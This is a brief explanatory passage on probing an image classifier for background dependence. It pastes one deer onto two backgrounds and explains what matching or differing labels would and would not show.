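For this reason, the procedure looks for inputs on which relations disagree, whether or not those inputs are new. If a researcher pastes the same deer onto two backgrounds and the classifier labels the images as two different species, the background has affected the answer, whatever the training data contained. If it labels both images "deer", the result is harder to interpret. The classifier may have learned to ignore backgrounds, or it may have been trained on so many deer in both settings that it would still fail on a rarer animal.
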